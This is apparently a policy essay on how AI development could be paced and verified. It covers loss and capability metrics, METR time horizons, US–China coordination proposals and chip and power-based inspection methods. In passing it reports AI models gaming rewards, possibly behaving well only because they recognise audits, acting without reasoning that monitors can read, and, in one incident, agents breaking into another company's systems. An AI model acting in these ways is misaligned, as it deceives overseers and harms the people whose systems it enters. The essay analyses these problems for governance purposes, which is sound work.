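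Anthropic's curve bends less. On its own scale, the loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, then about twice as fast to 0.225 in an unreleased model in November 2026. Much of that speed-up disappears if only released models are counted, so a limit based only on releases could miss an acceleration inside the company.

The two companies' figures, 0.225 for Anthropic and 0.732 for OpenAI, also can't be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. If one model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another divides it into 2,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.52, the total loss is 1,040 for both, so they predict the passage equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a correction based on such totals. The companies would still need a common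 test, which an outside evaluator could write and keep secret, since a model that had trained on the text would predict it too well.

### Task length and AI's share of research

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. People understand hours more easily than points on an index. But METR is running out of suitable tasks. According to an Anthropic essay republished by 53AI, METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

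The length of a task also depends on who does it. Gregory Lewis points out that METR's own engineers finished some tasks about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to set the times. He also reports that when someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about a quarter, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. A developer near a limit could therefore, in principle, get under it by making its model better at short tasks.

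The share of AI research done by AI is closest to what worries both companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track it, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The share is hard to turn into a limit, however. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

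| Share done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 98% | 50 times |

An evaluator who estimated the share at 95% when it was 98% would think that research was going 20 times as fast as before, when it was going 50 times as fast. The measure is least reliable when the danger is greatest. Estimating the speed directly, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn, is better, but it requires access to a company's secrets. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its report had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

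### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

Although the two companies disagree about loss, both want to prevent recursive self-improvement that people don't control, and both accept that capabilities should not advance until oversight improves. Their positions on measurement also overlap. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan praises him for publishing the figures and would keep loss as an early warning.

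Kaplan's main objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compares OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, in figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

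A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Ben Lorica points out the same gap and thinks AI's share of the development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention.

Loss may also be easy to game. A developer can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, by changing how pretraining winds down or adding other goals to it, and has little commercial reason not to, because customers don't pay for a low loss. But Davidmanheim thinks that, barring deliberate sabotage, most other measures would be easier to game. Even without gaming, loss doesn't track ability closely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

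They also disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin, because it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan also concedes that Fable 5.2 was the best at noticing tests, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the audits as tests.

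OpenAI worries that stronger pretrained models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning would miss it. In OpenAI's data, models do more without written reasoning as loss falls. Kaplan replies that the monitors can improve along with the models. Nobody has shown which danger is greater, so limiting both loss and the finished model's abilities would be safer than limiting only one.

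Their ideas about when to slow down differ too. Pachocki wants a line that no developer crosses until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read written reasoning. Kaplan supports keeping each new internal model out of capabilities research for a number of days, and Amodei wants this waiting period in law. If monitoring never improves, Pachocki's line would stop development for good, while a waiting period alone would let it continue with models that nobody can oversee. Amodei's pacing principle would also stop development at set levels of capability.

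Kaplan would rely on embedded evaluators and independent testers to check the measurements. According to the Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mentions an outside checker, although OpenAI has given outside evaluators access for other purposes. Altman and Brockman disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Without an outside check, rivals can rely only on the company's own account of what such a pause involved.

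Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own index in November, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a limit on that index would probably stop Anthropic first. These figures give little support to the suspicion that Anthropic chose a measure that suits it. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

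### Limits without a true scale

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A test score may put two models in the right order, but it can't show how much better one is, just as scoring 6 out of 10 in mathematics does not make someone 50% better at it than a person who scores 4.

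The capabilities index has the same problem, because its equal steps come from the formula that Epoch chose. Models at 130, 140 and 150 are equally spaced on the index. But Epoch could replace every ability C with e^(C/10), do the same for the difficulties, and rewrite the formula to match. The second step would then be 2.7 times as large as the first, yet no test result could show which version was right, because both predict exactly the same scores.

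Task length has a natural unit, but measuring progress with it can still produce strange results. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added another 426. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis also suspects that part of the speed-up in 2024 came from newer tests that distinguish more finely between reasoning models. If so, the same distortion would affect both the index and the time horizon, and their agreement would be weak evidence of a real acceleration.

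If Lewis is right, some kinds of limit don't make sense. A rule that capability may rise by at most five points a year, or that loss may fall by at most 0.03, would allow a small advance in one year and a huge one in the next. There would also be no exchange rate between points of capability and points of safety.

A ceiling on capability requires only a ranking of models. Developers could agree not to train a model that beats a named existing one on a fixed set of secret tests until monitors can catch a stated share of planted sabotage attempts. Stretching the scoring scale wouldn't affect this ceiling, because the same models would still score above the named one. A waiting period also works because days are equal units, though someone must still decide which models are new enough to have to wait.

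Even the ranking of models is only roughly reliable. A model that is unusually good at programming may rank first on one mix of tests and second on another, so the developers would have to fix the mix in advance and replace tests as models master them. They also couldn't tell from the scores how far a ceiling was from the danger. They would need to set the ceiling cautiously, raise it in small steps and test for specific dangers after each step.

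Developers would also need to know when to raise the limit. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone has, or will soon find, a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Pachocki's milestone could settle this if developers wrote it down precisely before they reached the limit. If they left it vague, the decision to resume would return to the executives whose judgement the limit was supposed to replace.

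## What could the United States and China agree to, and could each check the other?

A limit on the pace of AI is unlikely to last unless it covers both the United States and China. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carry out most frontier training runs, and their Chinese counterparts are Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. A rule made now would only need to bind about nine companies. China Focus thinks this small number makes an agreement on AI more workable than one on trade, but that the advantage won't last long.

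The United States and China could agree to anything from an emergency hotline to a joint halt on developing advanced AI. The more each side gives up, the more it stands to lose if the other cheats. Ambitious agreements therefore depend on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping its word.

### A line for emergencies

So far the two governments have agreed mainly to talk. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical official statements. China's State Council wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI" (super intelligence), President Trump's name for all AI. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two agreements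 without further detail. Neither government defined an incident in these statements or promised to report one.

The channel would be most useful if an American model broke into Chinese computers, or the reverse, and the victim had to judge whether it was under attack. But officials can pass on only what they know, and in July 2026 OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the White House would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week.

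A hotline also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline costs little and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it leaves every decision to whoever is in office.

*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can check whether the other is keeping that promise.

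Chinese commentators disagree about why the talks are happening. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents an earlier summit, in May, as a step towards handling AI more pragmatically while competition intensifies. Before the September visit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If Beijing also believes it is winning, it has less reason to accept a limit.

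### Common safety standards

The next step up would be to agree on standards. Before the summit, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Even defining a frontier model is difficult, as the outdated threshold in American state laws shows.

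The governments could also share tests for dangerous abilities and methods of containing AI agents. Each country would benefit from using these even if the other did not, because an AI that escaped a Chinese developer would probably harm China too, so little verification would be needed. These measures could make each company's work safer but would not remove the fear of falling behind.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control.

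Xi's statement about human control suggests that China could accept the general principle. The independent checks matter more, because the compact would be a first step towards verification if they allowed foreign experts to examine a country's models, whereas governments would still have to trust what the others reported if each checked only its own companies.

### Plan A: slow down together

The most detailed proposal for a joint limit on pace is *AI 2040*, a scenario known as Plan A. It was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this but does not predict it. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, the group gives something like Plan A a 5–20%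 chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

Under the plan, the United States and China would first tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. The governments would then trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

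Next, companies would have to publish their research, including how they design and train their models and what is running in their research data centres. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they should be open about "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations would also stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could cheat between visits or pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research. If the activity logs were public, rival companies and academics could spot either almost at once.

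Each side would give something up. The United States would lose its lead in algorithms, because Chinese companies could read the recipes. China would accept a lasting American advantage in computing power. Both countries would lose the ability to race in secret. Kokotajlo treats these terms as a starting point for bargaining.

AI would still advance, but under a shared limit on capability that the two governments would raise together until the mid-2030s. They would then pause at AI about as able as the best human experts. Companies would keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

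Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for aiming at about a decade rather than fifty years:

- Arms agreements tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell into suspension in 2023 and expired in 2026.
- A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might eventually succeed. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than ten years.
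- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous AI.

The deal has to last until the alignment work is done, so each government also needs a way to punish cheating. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres might be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country.

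### Would either side carry out the threat?

Plan A needs this threat partly because the deal itself would make a later race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040, while companies held back on software. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes runaway AI research about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take:

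In 2033: 365 days / 5² ≈ 15 days

In 2040: 365 days / 5⁴ ≈ 14 hours

If the deal collapsed in 2040, the other side might have less than a day to notice and respond.

Forethought also doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, fear of retaliation could stop a country from punishing a cheat, whereas in nuclear deterrence it stops a country from striking first. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. By 2040 much of both economies could depend on these data centres. China would also fall further behind, from roughly half of America's computing power to a tenth, because each country would be left mainly with its older chips.

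Kokotajlo replies that the punishment is supposed to be costly. A government should use it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's dash for superintelligence, and handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. That works if the leader fears superintelligence enough to accept an economic disaster. This part of Plan A therefore still depends on who is in charge, because a leader who doubts the danger might hesitate, and a rival might count on that.

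Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove any person who, like Stanislav Petrov, might recognise a false alarm. Forethought also suggests that countries stop building more computing power and let software improve slowly instead. If the agreement then broke down, the result would be less explosive, but secret projects could more easily copy the better software.

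*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains how the two countries would watch and threaten each other but not how they would make decisions. Kokotajlo himself worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. A written rule for raising the ceiling would make that less likely, for the same reasons as a published standard for blocking a model at home.

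Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One tentative idea is to make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which would cut the share for research and training from perhaps half today to 20%. This might slow American progress by a quarter to a half. Kokotajlo expects it to slow Chinese companies too, because they copy much of what American companies do.

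### A joint halt, and deterrence without a treaty

In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, drafted a treaty to stop its development altogether. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

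- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Researchers may not work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

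People could still use existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades, until alignment research had a record of success over many years.

Scher and colleagues disagree with Plan A mainly about using AI to solve alignment. They think AIs as able as top human experts might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem in time, so they would halt development before anyone built such AIs. Kokotajlo has some sympathy for this approach but fears that a new president could abandon the treaty before anyone had made enough progress.

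A third approach needs no agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this may be stable if governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

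| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Advances under a shared ceiling | Stops | Advances until a rival feels threatened |
| What the United States gives up | Its lead in algorithms | Its technological lead | The hope of winning without interference |
| What China gives up | The chance to match American computing power | The chance to overtake | The same |
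| Response to a violation | Destroying the newer data centres | Sanctions, then stronger measures | Sabotage, possibly military attack |
| Duration | About a decade | Possibly decades | As long as the threat is believable |

Deterrence by sabotage is the easiest of these to start, because nobody has to sign anything. But a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence how close its rival was to a breakthrough, so it might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Plan A relies on a similar threat but gives both sides much better information and a less violent way to act on it.

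### What each side could check

To verify limits on AI, inspectors must confirm that companies are using their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is doing secret work in known data centres or hiding other data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table adds records, satellites and inspections.

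| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought chips and where they should be | Smuggled chips and gaps in old records | Partly |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Inspectors on site | Missing chips, extra cables, tampering | What the chips are computing | The skills exist, but no agreement gives access |
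| Security features in chips | Which programs and models a chip runs | Misuse of old chips or chips with secret flaws | Basic features exist, but not secure enough for rivals |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Cheating that defeats the tap or its analysis | In development |
| Power and other physical sensors | Undeclared computing and some signs of training | Training disguised as other work | Early tests |
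| Interviews | Inconsistent stories | Staff who lie well | Yes, with access to staff |
| Whistleblower programmes | Cheating that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Well-kept secrets | Yes, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Records work best for new chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the special memory those processors need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a licensed data centre.

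A chip's security features could keep a protected log of what the chip runs. This would be the clearest evidence, but China would have to trust chips designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones, and either side might suspect a hidden flaw. Network taps avoid some of this problem because both countries could examine the device before installing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores placing the tap at the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, which is a simpler location.

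Inspectors can also check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the parts are falsely recorded and inspectors repeat 60 of them, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one false part. This method can detect lies about the declared run, but not a second, undeclared run.

To find a second run, inspectors can compare the power a data centre uses with the amount its declared work should need, but even a small error in that comparison could hide a run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and inspectors cannot account for 5% of the computing. That 5% is equivalent to 500 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 58 days.

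The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. Chips that train a model together tend to work in step, which makes their power use pulse regularly. In simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training produces a pulse about once a second, while serving customers does not. But filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around the pulse could hide it and leave the rest of the signal unchanged. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures closer to the chip, using the electric current that supplies an Nvidia H200. Its recordings include training hidden within work declared as serving customers, the kind of cheating that inspectors would have to catch.

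These are early experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, and that power readings alone cannot distinguish training from work such as climate simulation. Researchers also had not systematically tested software that recognises AI training against people trying to fool it.

Combining verification methods should help. If six independent checks each caught half of all violations, only 1.6% would escape all six. But a shared error, such as a false list of chips, could defeat several checks at once.

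### The hidden data centre

Finding secret sites is probably the weakest part of verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, inspectors will lose the ability to find secret sites before the ability to monitor known ones.

Epoch AI used public information to identify data centres containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 78% of the chips to an owner, but knowing the owner does not always reveal the location. Governments could demand private records and send inspectors, so locating 98.5% of the chips, as Plan A estimates, may be achievable, but no government has tried. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips worldwide.

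Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI treaty would forbid unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100s, far fewer than satellites can reliably detect. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three days.

Sixteen H100s would need five years to train a model that requires 10^24 operations today, so the draft treaty's limit makes sense for now. But better algorithms would weaken it. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, while the more recent estimate used earlier for compute caps is a factor of six. The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match the same model as algorithms improve.

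| Time from now | If efficiency improves threefold a year | If it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5 years |
| After 1 year | 20 months | 10 months |
| After 2 years | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| After 3 years | 2 months | 8 days |

This is why the MIRI treaty restricts research as well as chips. Plan A does nearly the opposite and has research published, so a secret project could read it and use it. Kokotajlo argues that the declared projects would still stay ahead because they would have far more computing power. He adds that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's large companies could do it in months, so having no deal would be even more dangerous. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that either side could trust the deal once a small project was enough to reach superintelligence.

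Hidden research on algorithms is harder to detect than hidden chips, because much of it leaves no physical trace. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Larger projects are more likely to be reported. If each person in a project independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92% for a project of 500 people and 22% for a project of 50.

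If AI takes over most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so interviews will become less useful. The AIs doing the research will need chips, but from outside, those chips may appear to be running a permitted model for customers. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using the model for, which is much more intrusive than checking whether anyone was training a new one.

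### Missiles and germs

Cold War arms control depended heavily on what inspectors could count. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors counted the declared missiles, watched their destruction and could visit declared sites at short notice.

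American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans had equipment to X-ray what came out. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

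The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

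Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, but Britain learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected. This shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers where speaking out is dangerous. The example above assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but fear and loyalty can silence almost everyone at once. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, an excuse that mutual inspections might have removed.

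Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles, because the chips are made in known factories. How the chips are used is harder to check, because the same equipment can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose, just as a laboratory can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons.

A simple ban can avoid part of this difficulty. Under the INF Treaty, a banned missile was a violation wherever inspectors found it and whatever its intended use. The MIRI treaty's limit on unmonitored chips works the same way. Plan A's capability ceiling would be harder to verify because inspectors would also have to understand what was happening inside approved data centres.

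### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import, but since 19 November 2026 a company has needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

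The rule gives the United States something valuable to trade, since it could offer to restore some of this access in return for inspections. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use their chips could replace some blanket export bans.

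Export controls on chips can also make inspections harder to agree on and carry out. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of smuggling. If smugglers have brought in chips that even the Chinese government cannot find, the government may be unable to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and American officials will suspect it of hiding the chips. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

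The new rule could make this problem worse. When a Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data centre, American officials have some chance of learning where the chips are and who uses them. If the company uses smuggled chips, officials lose that information. If it uses Chinese-made chips, American sales records won't cover them, and inspectors will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

The United States can bargain with its chip export controls only if China believes it would lift them. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, published by The Washington Sun in December 2026, reports that Congress is considering tougher controls in its annual defence bill. If Congress writes them into law without letting the president relax them in exchange for verification, American negotiators will have less to offer.

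## Is coordination on AI infeasible?

Many people who would welcome a coordinated slowdown think it cannot happen. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, asks what exactly would prevent it. She accepts that arguments about arms races and game theory sound believable in the abstract, and that an ordinary person would face real obstacles to arranging a slowdown. But Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, yet keep racing. She thinks that they, at least, should find coordination fairly tractable.

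Suppose the four discussed a pause and decided they all wanted one. Grace asks whether anyone believes it would still fail to happen, or that they couldn't persuade the other people they needed or work out how to verify and enforce it. The leader of China is one of those other people, so she lists possible difficulties with him too. Perhaps none of the four has his phone number, or he would refuse to talk to them. He might be beyond reason, or determined to build AI even if it endangered his own country, or they might have nothing he wants. She evidently doubts all of this, and writes of the four, "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this." They are rich, powerful and clever, and they include a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

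Her post is almost entirely questions, so it doesn't show that coordination is easy. But anyone who calls it infeasible should be able to say which step would fail.

### Borrowed power

One reader of Grace's post answered with the writer Samo Burja's distinction between owned and borrowed power. People keep owned power whatever others think of them, but they can lose borrowed power if those who lent it take it back. On this view, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis borrow their power from investors, directors and staff, who want them to build AI and would replace them if they stopped. Musk owns more of his companies but still needs investors who expect growth. Xi Jinping's power depends least on AI, so he would be the freest of the five to stop.

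OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the staff and Microsoft got Altman reinstated, supports part of this. A chief executive who lost the support of both might not last long. But the people whose support executives need don't all want speed. About 1,200 employees of leading developers signed the July 2026 statement asking for tools to slow AI down, so an executive who slowed down might please many of the staff.

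The argument has also weakened for Amodei since April. The share structure in Anthropic's stock market filing will let the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. Hassabis has no such control over his employer, Alphabet.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have dismissed its chief executive for being too slow. This is only weak evidence that a chief executive could slow down and keep the job, because none has yet chosen a delay long enough to cost investors a great deal. If one did and kept the job, the argument that chief executives only borrow their power from investors would look much weaker.

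A simpler answer to Grace is that the four could coordinate but don't want to, or don't trust one another. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and later sued it, so he may not want another private deal. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and doesn't want to stop. These are real obstacles, but they depend on what a few people believe, so a change of mind or of chief executive could remove them.

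### Too much money

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, says most people realise there is too much money at stake to simply stop. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors who paid for rapid growth could sell their shares if the company gave up that growth.

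Berkowitz adds that the choice may really be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". Eleven days after the share sale, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The week before, the shares had fallen below their original price of $83. Parekh reports that they rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes the same jump. Investors didn't panic, but one morning's trading can't show that they like caution. They may have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter, or expected the laws Amodei proposed the same day to slow his rivals as well. Their reaction to a delay that let a competitor take many of Anthropic's customers would be a much better test.

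The political communication scholar Dave Karpf also thinks money largely determines where a new technology goes, but he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. If he is right, the financial argument counts mainly against voluntary restraint. A rule that slowed every company would still reduce profits, but no company would lose customers to a faster rival.

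### The lead over China

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, makes the best-known argument against slowing down. He opposes an approval system for AI like the one for medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." Amodei partly agrees. In September he wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security.

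This argument sets a limit on how far the United States can slow down alone, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and China doesn't react to an American slowdown. If the lead is L months and American developers slow down by a fraction s, the lead lasts L/s months. With Sacks's figures:

| American speed, compared with before | How long the lead lasts |
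|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6–9 months |
| 50% | 12–18 months |
| 75% | 2–3 years |
| 90% | 5–7½ years |

A gentle slowdown can therefore last for years. But on Sacks's estimate, it can't delay American AI from reaching any given level by more than six to nine months in total without China taking the lead. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. To get that much time, the United States would need a longer lead, or it would need China to slow down too.

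The lead would last longer than the table suggests if Daniel Kokotajlo is right that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. The best evidence would come from measuring the gap between American and Chinese models before and after a substantial American slowdown.

Many safety measures would also cause very little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that meeting safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce that advantage by perhaps 1–2%. A 2% reduction would leave it with 9.8 times as much. Most people who want a complete pause want one that includes China.

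Some critics doubt that the United States and China are in a single AI race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* describes an American lead in large models and software and a Chinese lead in physical AI, such as robots. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

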